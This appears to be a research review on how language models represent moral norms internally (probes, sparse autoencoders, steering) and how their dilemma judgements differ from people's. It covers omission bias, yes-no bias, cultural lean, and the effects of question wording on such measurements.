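Sparse autoencoders offer a way to divide a broad category like a foundation. Yu and colleagues took the ten features closest to each foundation's vector at every fourth layer and collected the web passages that activated each feature most strongly. GPT-5.1 described the pattern in these passages, and five reviewers checked the descriptions and corrected about 8% of them.

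In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, the team reports that care breaks down into features for physical suffering and for emotional distress. The example feature for physical suffering fits, since it activates strongly on a passage about rabbits being eaten alive by maggots. But the paper's own list describes the example feature for emotional distress as "organizational management systems, methods, and processes" and assigns it to authority. At least one of the two descriptions must be wrong, so the split between the two kinds of suffering is poorly supported.

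Many of the other features seem to represent topics rather than norms. Those assigned to care include one for descriptions of low-calorie food, and those assigned to authority include one for job titles with the word "assistant". The reviewers confirmed no loyalty features. One feature for atrocities activates strongly on the title of Christopher Marlowe's play *The Massacre at Paris*. A model presumably needs such a feature to discuss massacres as well as to condemn them, so switching it off might damage the model's ability to discuss history more than it changes its moral judgments. Liga and colleagues had found a similar problem, with features that mostly detected the word "morally".

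The features also appear at different depths. In the two Llama models they line up best with the foundation vectors around layers 15 to 19 of 32. In Qwen2.5 7B the match is good at layer 3, poor in the middle and best at layer 23, and in Qwen3 30B it rises sharply only at layer 39. Reblitz-Richardson could tell moral from neutral sentences with probes at the first layer of OLMo, where the activations contain little more than the words themselves. Researchers can find some information about morality at almost any layer, but in the early layers it may only reflect vocabulary.

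### The same norms in English and Chinese

If a direction represents a norm and not just English words, it should also work in another language. Hu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1 with 15,222 sentences, which Gemini 3 Pro wrote based on words from an English and a Chinese dictionary of moral terms. The sentences came in pairs that opened the same way, such as with a visit to an animal shelter, but one ended with a virtuous act and the other with a vicious one.

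A single probe first had to sort the sentences into ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each foundation. It did best in the middle layers, with 65.6% correct in English at layer 17 and about 63% in Chinese. Guessing would give 10%. The team then trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each class in each language, tested it in the other language, and computed the gap

$$\delta = \text{accuracy}(\text{English} \to \text{Chinese}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{Chinese} \to \text{English}).$$

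| Result | Classes | Gap $\delta$, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese probes transfer better | Care, fairness (virtue), loyalty (vice) | Care -0.28, loyalty -0.29 |
| English probes transfer better | Authority (virtue), sanctity (virtue) | Authority 0.22, sanctity 0.30 |
| Both transfer well | Sanctity (vice) | Under 0.06 either way |
| Both transfer poorly | Fairness (vice), loyalty (virtue), authority (vice) | Under 0.06 either way |

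Hu and colleagues describe this as a "shared yet different" moral subspace. The shared part looks small, since only degradation, the vice opposed to sanctity, transfers well in both directions. They attribute the lopsided results to culture, suggesting for instance that Chinese sentences about care draw on the Confucian idea of *ren*, a benevolence that goes beyond avoiding harm.

A simpler explanation may be that the two datasets differ. The Chinese sentences are not translations of the English ones, and there are more than twice as many of them. The two dictionaries also classify different things under the same heading. The Chinese one counts taking part in a demonstration as a vice against authority and refusing bribes as a form of loyalty, while an English speaker would probably classify refusing bribes as fairness. A probe may fail on such examples because of how the dictionary classifies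 them, so the study doesn't establish how far the model's own norms differ between the languages. It is better evidence that a correction tested only in English may not work in Chinese.

### Separate foundations or one axis of approval?

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (ICML 2026) covers 13 open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and six moral systems, including deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), utilitarianism (which judges them by their consequences) and virtue ethics (which looks at character). In these models, the moral signal that affects the answers lies in a shared "endorsement subspace" with few dimensions, where each system has its own direction. In interventions, one system's direction could substitute for another's, though not equally well in every case. The subspace already exists in base models. Supervised fine-tuning,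 in which developers train a model on example answers, reshapes it more than the later training on people's preferences does.

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, argue against the view that models represent morality on a single axis of good and bad. They used the ETHICS benchmark, which has separate parts for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and common sense, and trained a probe on each part in six models. They reasoned that if there were only one axis, every probe should work about equally well on every part. But in Llama-3.3 70B, a probe trained on deontology reached 67% accuracy on virtue, while one trained on common sense reached 51% on justice, which is chance level. The parts of ETHICS also differ in format, however, and when the team reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes'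 predictions correlated only weakly with their original ones. The common sense probe may therefore fail on justice because the format is different, even if the model uses the same axis for common sense and justice.

Reblitz-Richardson measured the overlap more directly. At a middle layer of the smallest OLMo model, the six foundation directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26. Six non-moral concepts, including tense, sentiment and grammaticality, came to 0.013 with the same method. If several directions of length 1 overlap equally with similarity $c$, one can write each as

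$$v_i = \sqrt{c}\, s + \sqrt{1-c}\, u_i,$$

where $s$ is common to all of them and the $u_i$ are at right angles to $s$ and to each other. With $c = 0.26$, about a quarter of each direction's squared length is shared and three quarters belong to the foundation alone. The shared part might still be emotional charge instead of morality, because the study had no control for that. It appeared early in training: the average similarity rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps and then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000, as the foundations drew apart.

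When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the 7B model's moral activations without using labels, the clusters also barely matched the foundations, scoring 0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different properties of a text. Yu's vectors track which moral concern is at stake, and the endorsement subspace tracks the model's approval or disapproval. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) found two such properties represented separately in each of three instruction-tuned models. One direction distinguished questions about rules from questions about consequences, another distinguished permission from prohibition, and each had a correlation below 0.04 with the other's property. On new phrasings, though, the direction for rules and consequences did only modestly better than methods that use words alone. The most plausible reading is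 that models represent some information about the kind of wrong involved but rely largely on a common signal to produce a verdict. This reading also fits Liga and colleagues' earlier finding that the same attention heads serve moral and non-moral approval.

### What this means for removing one norm

Suppose somebody wants a model to give less weight to sanctity and leave care alone. If they subtract an activation's component along the sanctity direction $v_1$, as in the BERT example, the new activation $h'$ has this score on the care direction $v_2$:

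$$v_2 \cdot h' = v_2 \cdot h - (v_1 \cdot v_2)(v_1 \cdot h).$$

If the two directions are at right angles, the last term is zero and care is unaffected. With a similarity of 0.26, a text that scored 10 on sanctity loses 2.6 from its care score. If the directions coincide, both scores become zero. Loyalty and authority, which nearly coincide in Yu's comparisons of Reddit posts, would presumably be much harder to separate than sanctity and care.

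One way around this is to remove only the part of $v_1$ that is orthogonal to every other foundation. This leaves the other scores unchanged, but it also leaves in place the part that sanctity shares with them. If the model bases its verdicts mainly on that shared part, the edit will change how it represents the topic without changing the verdict. The ICML study's results suggest this difficulty, since a direction that can substitute for another may also compensate for its removal. The study also found that steering changes a model's overall approval about as readily as it changes the emphasis on one framework, so rebalancing the frameworks is likely to make the model more or less approving in general.

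Even if the foundations were fully separate, an editor would have only five or six controls. Sanctity covers incest, desecrated graves and, for some people, meat. None of these studies has found a direction for a single norm, such as the one against eating meat. Reblitz-Richardson also built directions for 15 kinds of moral dilemma, such as care against authority. On average, the two foundations involved accounted for at most about 12% of each direction. Editing the foundation directions would leave the rest in place, though much of it may reflect the narrative style of the dilemmas.

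### Why readable information need not affect behaviour

A probe shows that information about a norm is present in the activations. It doesn't show that later layers use it. As a simplification, suppose that the rest of the model turns an activation into a verdict by computing $r \cdot h$ for some fixed direction $r$, while a researcher's probe reads the direction $w$. Moving the activation a distance $\alpha$ along $w$ changes the verdict by

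$$r \cdot (h + \alpha w) - r \cdot h = \alpha\,(r \cdot w).$$

If $r$ and $w$ are at right angles, the change is zero for any $\alpha$, however accurate the probe. An accurate probe can have such a $w$ because the property it detects and the property the model uses occur together in the researcher's examples. For instance, sentences about cruelty contain words such as "hurt", and a probe can detect those words while the model uses something else.

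Xu and colleagues found that when their probes for deontology and utilitarianism confidently disagreed about a scenario, a model's answers varied more from one attempt to the next, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. This could mean that the two signals compete to determine the answer, but hard scenarios might also cause both the disagreement and the variation. Adding the probes' directions to the activations shifted the models' preference between option A and option B but did not improve their moral accuracy, so the probes had apparently learned something about the layout of the questions.

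Other directions do affect behaviour. Yu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues changed models' answers by adding their vectors, and Shi corrected errors on questions about rules without altering verdicts on questions about consequences. But a strong enough vector can change an answer through a route that the model rarely uses, so these results may not show how the model normally works. Removing a direction tests more directly whether the model normally uses it, but can miss that use if the model has a second copy of the information elsewhere. Researchers who want to correct a norm therefore need evidence from interventions on the verdicts in question, and cannot rely on a probe's accuracy.

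## How do models' moral judgements differ from people's?

Researchers compare models' moral judgements with people's by giving both the same dilemmas. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, did this with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

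### The comparison with Americans

In the first of four studies, the models and 285 Americans answered 22 questions. Thirteen were moral dilemmas in which following a rule conflicts with getting the best result, and nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the common good. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, gives an example of each: whether to allow a medically assisted suicide, and whether to save water during a drought. The second study, with 474 new participants, used reworded versions of the dilemmas. The third, with 491, used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

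A dilemma about a roommate, which appears in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, helps to separate the two biases. Somebody has an important call, and their roommate has a serious problem. One can vary whether the call has already started and which option the question names:

| Situation | Question | What "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the call to help? | Stay on the call (no change) |
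| On the call | Do you stay on the call rather than help? | Leave and help |
| With the roommate, before the call | Do you go to the call? | Stay and help (no change) |
| With the roommate, before the call | Do you stay and help rather than go? | Go to the call |

Someone who puts the roommate first answers yes, no, no, yes. A model with a complete omission bias always leaves things as they are, so it answers no, yes, no, yes. A model that simply prefers the word "no" gives it four times. As differences in the probability $P$ of choosing to help, the two biases are

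$$\text{omission bias} = P(\text{help} \mid \text{helping needs no change}) - P(\text{help} \mid \text{helping needs a change}),$$

$$\text{no bias} = P(\text{help} \mid \text{"no" means help}) - P(\text{help} \mid \text{"yes" means help}).$$

In the questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it didn't. By the first formula, the models' omission bias was therefore about 49 percentage points, and people's was close to zero.

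Cheung and colleagues also report that the models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems, but in these figures the difference appears only when the altruistic choice is to carry on as before. If that were the case in half the questions, the models would choose the altruistic option about 75% of the time and people 50%, even though the models were no more likely than people to take action for others.

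Dolan reports that in the moral dilemmas, where people also had an omission bias, the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. In many well-known dilemmas, acting both breaks a rule and saves more lives, so a model that refuses to push one person off a bridge to save five, for example, could be following the rule or just avoiding action. Because the models still preferred inaction when acting broke no rule, respect for rules cannot fully explain the preference.

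The clearest measurements of the yes-no bias come from the Reddit dilemmas. People's judgements differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between a question and its reverse, while the four models' judgements differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points, about two to seven times as much. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models on 20 versions of such dilemmas and still found that the question's form affected their judgements, though it did not always push them towards "no".

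### Is fine-tuning the source?

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chat model had strong omission and yes-no biases, and the other two did not. They conclude that both biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications".

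Centaur shows that fine-tuning doesn't always produce these biases. The cause must be something particular to how developers make chatbots, perhaps the example answers they train on or the ratings they collect. The study cannot separate the effects of these because the chat model had gone through all of the developer's tuning.

The base model's lack of bias is harder to interpret. A model that answered at random would score zero on both formulas, and base models have had no training in answering questions. The result therefore supports the conclusion only if the model's answers also varied sensibly from one dilemma to another. This objection applies less to Centaur, but Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, which could itself explain why it responds as people do. All three versions also belong to one model family, and Yu and colleagues found for the moral foundations that the same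 kind of tuning can have opposite effects in different families. On this evidence, chatbot tuning is the most likely cause of the biases in Llama 3.1 and a reasonable guess for the other models.

### How common is omission bias in other models?

Lee and colleagues point out that thirteen dilemmas are a small set for ranking models or telling which kinds of conflict cause the most trouble. Their benchmark, which includes the injured deer example, has 218 scenarios. Every model had to answer with only "yes" or "no". The table shows, for nine of the 13 models, the share of scenarios in which the model chose inaction in both versions or action in both.

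| Model | "No" in both versions | "Yes" in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% |

In each of the three open-weight families that Lee and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model was less likely to answer "no" twice. They don't treat this as a general rule, because the larger and smaller versions may also differ in their training data and tuning.

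Cheung and colleagues found a strong preference for inaction in four models, including GPT-4o, but on this benchmark GPT-4o chose action both times slightly more often than it chose inaction both times. The two teams used different dilemmas and prompts, and possibly different releases of the model, which may explain the conflicting results. Any claim that GPT-4o has an omission bias should therefore name the test.

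The rates also overstate how often a model would answer "no" twice on an ordinary set of hard dilemmas. To build the benchmark, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer 657 scenarios from the perspective of each of five moral theories, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept those on which at least two theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On average, the eight models in the main test answered "no" twice in 30% of the chosen scenarios, compared with 17% of a random sample from all 657.

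A more basic problem is that "no" always means inaction in this benchmark, which is like asking only the first and third questions about the roommate. A model that prefers the word "no" gets the same score as one that prefers to do nothing, and Cheung and colleagues found both tendencies in the same models. The results in the table may therefore partly reflect a yes-no bias. The benchmark also has no human sample, so it can rank models against each other but cannot show that any of them is worse than people.

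### Which values do models favour?

Even a consistent model can weigh moral concerns differently from most people. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave items based on Moral Foundations Theory to models from most of the major developers and compared their answers with those of the nationally representative sample from the original survey. The models relied on different foundations from the sample and from each other, and the differences grew as the models became more capable.

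Earlier work suggested the opposite. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Abdulhai and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely. Both results could hold if the small models of the time differed from people mainly because their answers were inconsistent, while recent models differ because they have consistent views of their own. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

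In 2024, Alejandro Tlaie gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to several models and found a strongly liberal profile in all of them except Llama 2 7B. American liberals tend to score high on care and fairness and lower on loyalty, authority and sanctity, while conservatives score more evenly across all five. A model with a liberal profile resembles American liberals in what it treats as morally relevant. This doesn't show that it would take their side on taxes or immigration, and the label may mean little in countries with different party divisions.

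Researchers also ask whether models are utilitarian, but the term covers two attitudes that don't always go together: impartial concern for everyone's welfare, and willingness to harm some people to help more. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested 15 models on both. Most strongly favoured impartial concern and rejected harming people as a means, a combination that matched neither ordinary people nor established moral theories. A single utilitarianism score would average the two attitudes and could make such a model seem closer to ordinary people than it is.

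*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* found a similar pattern. It gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same wording of 12 dilemmas that people had answered in earlier studies, and the models avoided direct harm more than the people did. Sometimes a model refused at first, saying that it had no moral preferences, and the researchers then told it to pick an option. Answers given under this pressure may differ from the advice users normally get.

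Huang's results warn against describing a model as utilitarian or rule-based at all. Huang had the models rate how acceptable each of the two courses in a dilemma was, using 24 differently worded scales, and took the difference:

$$\theta = \operatorname{avg}(\text{rating of the cost-benefit course}) - \operatorname{avg}(\text{rating of the rule-following course}).$$

The ratings run from 0 to 1, so $\theta$ runs from -1 to 1. Each model's scores across the dilemmas covered at least two thirds of that range, so the same model may endorse breaking a rule for the greater good in one case and firmly reject it in another. Models mostly agreed on which cases justified breaking the rule, and their ranking of the dilemmas moderately resembled people's. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 0.99 on a sacrificial dilemma labelled "Rwanda", where the average was -0.67. Its written explanations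 and free-text answers supported the same choice, so this was a real difference in judgement rather than an artefact of the rating scale.

### Which people?

Each of these gaps depends on who gave the human answers. The first study by Cheung and colleagues used a representative sample of 285 Americans. With that many respondents, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way when opinion is evenly split, far smaller than the 49-point difference in the helping questions. A larger American sample would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show how Nigerians would answer.

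*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used both first-language and second-language speakers. This matters because Albert Costa and colleagues found in 2014 that people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. The human benchmark can therefore shift with the language people read in, even if the culture and the case stay the same.

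The largest pool of human answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Millions of people from many countries took part, but they were volunteers, so they don't represent their countries as a survey sample would. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) tested models on this task in several languages and found that their preferences changed with the language and differed from people's, sometimes very strongly. Learning a language evidently doesn't give a model the norms of its speakers, which is consistent with what Hämmerl and colleagues found in sentence embeddings.

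*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tests three current models, from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, on ten personal dilemmas for users in ten countries and in seven languages. The researchers scored the 840 responses for individualism, which puts a person's own wishes before the expectations of family or group, and compared them with World Values Survey answers from the same countries. A positive gap means the advice was more individualist than the population.

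| Comparison | Gap between advice and survey |
|---|---|
| All ten countries | +0.76 |
| Nigeria | +1.85 |
| India | +0.82 |
| Japan | -0.43 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude had almost the same lean, and Gemini's was about a third of a standard deviation smaller. The lean was strongest in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and it reversed in dilemmas about authority at work.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* connects such leanings with training text that is mostly in English, which can tilt a model towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. That would explain the results for Nigeria and India better than those for Japan, the only country for which the advice was less individualist than the population. The researchers interpret the Japanese result as the models drawing on a traditional stereotype that no longer fits the survey. If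 so, the models apply Western norms too widely, and when they do adapt to a country, they may rely on an outdated picture of it. Pushing every answer towards collectivism would reduce the first problem but move the advice for Japan further from the population's views.

Telling the models which country the user lived in had a large effect on the advice of all three. Switching to the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and left GPT-5.4's about the same.

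The test for the overall lean ($t = 15.65$) treats 840 responses as independent, although they come from only three models and ten dilemmas. The evidence is therefore weaker than it looks, and another set of dilemmas could shift the average considerably, as the reversal in the workplace suggests. The study also compares advice to one person with what people say they value in general. Someone who tells an interviewer that children should obey their parents may still advise a friend to marry against the parents' wishes.

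### What a single correlation hides

Many studies summarise agreement with people in one correlation, like the 0.91 to 0.99 that Cho and colleagues reported for current models. An invented example shows how much such a number leaves out. Suppose that 100 people judge four cases, and that a model judges each of them 100 times:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who approve | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% |
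| Model's answers that approve | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Average approval is 50% for both people and the model, and the correlation between their judgements is 0.89. However, people are divided on every case, while the model's approval is always either 0% or 100%. The change in facts between cases 2 and 3 shifts people's approval by 10 percentage points and the model's by 100.

The average judgement, the spread of opinion and the response to the facts are therefore three separate things for a model to match. For a yes-or-no judgement with an approval rate of $p$, the spread is the variance $p(1-p)$. In case 2, people's variance is about 0.25, nearly the maximum, and the model's is zero.

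*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 with visitors to the Moral Machine. Broadly, the models shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but they were more uncompromising about them. Oh and Demberg later showed that the way such studies present the two options distorts the answers, and they argue that the earlier conclusions do not hold. The exact size of the differences Takemoto found is therefore doubtful.

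*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The models matched people better in some experiments than in others. Even where their answers correlated highly with people's, the models tended to exaggerate effects that exist in people, partly because their answers varied less than people's did.

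Huang's data suggest that low variation persists in newer models. When Huang repeated each rating question with settings that allow random variation, 40% of the questions got the same rating every time. This is a problem for researchers who want to use models in place of human participants, an idea that Cheung and colleagues mention. It is less clearly a fault in a model that gives advice, since a thoughtful person also gives the same answer when asked twice. An adviser should convey that other people disagree, and counting repeated answers doesn't measure whether a model does this.

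Of these measures, how judgements change with the facts is the most useful for correcting a bias, because it can show which fact the model treats wrongly. In the helping questions, whether helping required action strongly affected the models' choices but hardly affected people's. The correlation between models' and people's judgements over a whole set of dilemmas could still be high if other differences between the dilemmas had larger effects.

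### When agreement with people is itself a bias

Making the models more like people on that fact looks like an improvement, but in other cases it would copy a human mistake. Psychologists first described omission bias in people, and Lee and colleagues cite a 1990 study in which Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that uncertainty about a vaccine's risks made people more reluctant to vaccinate. A model that matched those participants exactly would sometimes advise parents to accept a larger risk from a disease to avoid a smaller one from a vaccine.

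The usual way of tuning chatbots may reinforce the problem. Developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Maximilian Maier, one of the three researchers behind the PNAS study, told PsyPost that such ratings are "insufficient to detect and avoid problematic biases". Each rater typically sees only one wording of a question. One rater may find "no" a sensible answer, and another may find "no" sensible for the opposite question, so nobody notices the contradiction.

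Whether omission bias is a mistake depends on the case and on one's moral theory. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone with that view could refuse to order the deer's death and also refuse to stop a friend who has decided on it, without contradicting themselves, because a different person is responsible in each version. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which a model recommends going ahead with an operation if it is already scheduled but advises against arranging it if it isn't. This is harder to defend because the patient's condition, the risks and the benefits are the same in both versions.

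Omission bias can be defended by the distinction between doing and allowing harm, but the yes-no bias has no such defence. "Do you leave the call?" and "Do you stay on the call?" describe the same situation and choice, so a person of any moral outlook should give opposite answers. Somebody correcting the yes-no bias can therefore aim to eliminate it, whereas aiming to eliminate omission bias would in effect reject that distinction.

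## How much of a measured bias comes from the wording of the question?

Suppose a model reads a dilemma about assisted suicide, is asked "Do you approve of helping? Answer only with yes or no", and answers "no". It may have judged that helping is wrong, or it may favour the word "no" or whichever option comes last, and might also answer "no" to "Do you oppose helping?". A researcher cannot tell which explanation is right from one answer, and they need different remedies. Rewording the question can get around a preference for a word or position, but it should not change a moral judgement.

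Reversing the question, as Cheung and colleagues did when they compared models with people, shows that a model contradicts itself but not why, because a model that tends to answer "no" contradicts itself in the same way as one that tends to pick the last option. Huang therefore varied the question, the order of the options and the answer labels independently, and collected 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas. The answers came from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, tested in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The main results cover 18 of the dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

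### Separating the judgement from the word

In each dilemma, one course breaks a moral rule for a better overall result and the other follows the rule. Huang's basic unit is a pair of questions that differ in one word, "Do you approve …?" and "Do you oppose …?". Let $p_+$ be the share of answers that favour the cost-benefit course when "yes" favours it, and $p_-$ the share when "no" favours it. Then

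$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-.$$

The stance $z$ runs from -1 (the model always favors the rule) to 1 (it always favors the cost-benefit option). The pull $b$ is positive if the model leans towards "yes" and negative if it leans towards "no". A preference for "no" lowers $p_+$ and raises $p_-$, so it largely cancels in their sum but remains in their difference.

For example, a model might answer "yes" to the "approve" question 20% of the time and "no" to the "oppose" question 90% of the time. Its stance is $0.2 + 0.9 - 1 = 0.1$, a slight lean towards the cost-benefit course, and its pull is $0.2 - 0.9 = -0.7$, a strong lean towards "no". A researcher who asked only one of the questions would report 20% or 90% support, depending on which one they asked. Another model that favours the course 55% of the time under both wordings has the same stance and no pull.

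Comparing the wrong pairs of answers can reverse the result. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on questions about legal texts and concluded that, in English, they lean towards "no" whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. The published counts don't support this. Braun compared the number of "no" answers to "Do you disagree that …?" with the number of times the model chose the disagreeing option in a neutral question, although "no" to the first question means agreement.

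In Huang's pairing, Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" to "Do you agree …?" for 67% of 3,394 English questions and "no" to "Do you disagree …?" for 41%, so $b$ is 0.26, a lean towards "yes". For three other models, $b$ is between 0.20 and 0.30, and for GPT-4o it is -0.02. These questions are about contract clauses rather than moral dilemmas, so the results don't contradict the lean towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found, but they do suggest that the direction of a yes-no bias depends on the model and the questions.

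### Separating the word from its position

In Braun's prompts "Yes" always came before "No", so even the corrected figures mix a preference for a word with a preference for a position. Huang asked every pair of questions in both orders. If $b_{\text{yes first}}$ and $b_{\text{no first}}$ are the two pulls, then

$$b_{\text{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(b_{\text{yes first}} + b_{\text{no first}}), \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(b_{\text{yes first}} - b_{\text{no first}}).$$

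A preference for a word points the same way in both orders, while a preference for a position changes direction.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had the largest apparent bias of all the configurations, -0.91 with "yes" printed first. It answered "yes" to only about 5% of the "approve" and "oppose" questions taken together. A consistent model would answer "yes" to half of them, because each "yes" to one question would go with a "no" to its opposite. With "no" printed first, the bias was about -0.49. The word term is therefore -0.70 and the position term is -0.21, a lean towards the last option.

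These figures are less precise than they look because Huang's scoring program could not find a plain "yes" or "no" in about a fifth of Sonnet 4.5's answers. That left only 43% of the planned sets of four questions complete. The bias is so large, though, that the missing answers are unlikely to change its direction.

Neutrality is unlikely to explain most of the effect in Huang's data. A neutral person can answer "no" to both questions without contradiction, since they neither approve nor oppose. But GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, by its own ratings, and had almost no preference for either word. Sonnet 4.5 was close to undecided on all 18 and had a very strong preference for one word.

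### A pull towards affirming

The word term still combines the effect of the word "yes" with the effect of affirming. To separate them, Huang had the model answer with letters instead, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Independently changing the verb, the meaning of the letters and their order gives eight versions of each question. If a model still affirms too often across all eight, it has what Huang calls verdict attachment, a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes.

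| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | GPT-5.6-Luna, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent bias | -0.91 | -0.08 |
| Part due to the word | -0.70 | -0.03 |
| Part due to the position | -0.21 | about -0.05 |
| Verdict attachment, measured with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |

An attachment of +0.42 means Luna affirmed about 71% of the time, while a consistent model would affirm exactly half the time. Neutrality cannot explain this, since nobody can sensibly both approve of and oppose the same course of action. With other labels, including numerals and plus and minus signs, Luna's attachment ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 across its three reasoning settings.

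Sonnet 4.5 would rank worst of the configurations, and Luna among the best, in a balanced audit that reverses the questions and the order of the options but keeps the words "yes" and "no". Huang thinks this ranking is backwards, because Sonnet 4.5's lean is mostly towards a word and a position, which an auditor can change, while Luna's is towards a kind of verdict and persists when the labels change. With letters as labels, however, Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards "B" by about 0.40 on the 11 dilemmas with enough readable answers.

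It is less clear how an ordinary yes/no test could miss Luna's attachment. A pull towards affirming should also make a model say "yes" more often, which should show up in the word term. Either a preference for the word "no" offset this pull, or the letter format helped create it.

Huang's supplement shows that the result also depends on how the question is reversed. Instead of changing one verb, Huang rewrote the whole question to propose the opposite course, as in the earlier pair "Do you leave the call?" and "Do you stay on the call?". Luna's attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and its word term went from -0.03 to -0.29. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias hardly changed, from -0.91 to -0.96. So a balanced audit ranks the two models wrongly when the question is reversed with "approve" and "oppose", but it may not when the question is reversed in other ways.

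### Answers in the model's own words

Huang also asked models to say in their own words what they would do, without offering "yes", "no" or letters as options. A second model then read each answer and recorded which course of action the answer favoured, or that it made no clear choice. Huang used two such readers, one Claude model and one GPT model, on 23,035 answers from 21 configurations.

Both readers found a clear choice in 97.5% of the answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both could score, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the answer made a choice at all. The stances in the free-text answers correlated with the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas (median 0.87 across the configurations) and equally well with $z$. Three quite different ways of asking thus ordered the dilemmas similarly, which is good evidence that the models have stances that don't depend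 on one answer format. But the free-text answers could still lean more towards one side overall than the ratings do.

Free text is harder to score when more than two answers are possible. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Two people sorted a sample of the free-text replies into five possible verdicts, including "everyone is at fault" and "no one is at fault", and agreed on only 66% of them. They agreed on 89% when the question was simply whether the narrator was to blame.

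The answer format also had a large effect in this study. Two structured formats, which differed in where the instructions appeared and whether the explanation came before the verdict, produced the same verdict in only 67.6% of cases. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added free text as a third format, all three agreed in 35.7%, though some of that drop may come from the difficulty of sorting the replies. Changing irrelevant details of the stories altered 7.5% of verdicts, within the 4% to 13% that changed between repeated runs. Retelling a story from another point of view altered 24.3%. The format comparison used a sample with equal numbers of four of the verdicts, so it probably contained more difficult cases than the forum does, but the gap between the effects of format and small edits is large.

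### Omission bias and undecided cases

Measuring omission bias also requires reversing what happens if nobody acts. For their benchmark, OMIT, Lee and colleagues took 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection and had GPT-5 rewrite them as pairs, like the two versions of the injured deer story. They told GPT-5 to avoid stories in which the agent would have to stop a superior, because a model's "no" might then reflect deference rather than a preference for inaction.

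The shares of double "no" and double "yes" answers are connected to Huang's measure:

$$P(\text{no in both}) - P(\text{yes in both}) = P(\text{no, version 1}) + P(\text{no, version 2}) - 1.$$

The right-hand side is the pull towards "no" on Huang's scale, with the sign reversed. For Gemma 3 12B it is $0.55 - 0.01 = 0.54$. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted in 15% of the scenarios, but the difference is close to zero ($0.06 - 0.09 = -0.03$) because the two kinds of conflict nearly cancel. An audit should therefore report both rates. Random answers would be "no" twice in 25% of scenarios and "yes" twice in another 25%, so a high rate of answering "no" twice indicates a preference only if the model answers "yes" twice less often.

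In OMIT, "no" always means inaction and always comes after "yes" in the prompt, so Gemma's 0.54 may combine omission bias with a preference for the word "no" and a preference for the second option. Adding Huang's reversals to each scenario would separate the three effects, but nobody has yet published OMIT results obtained this way.

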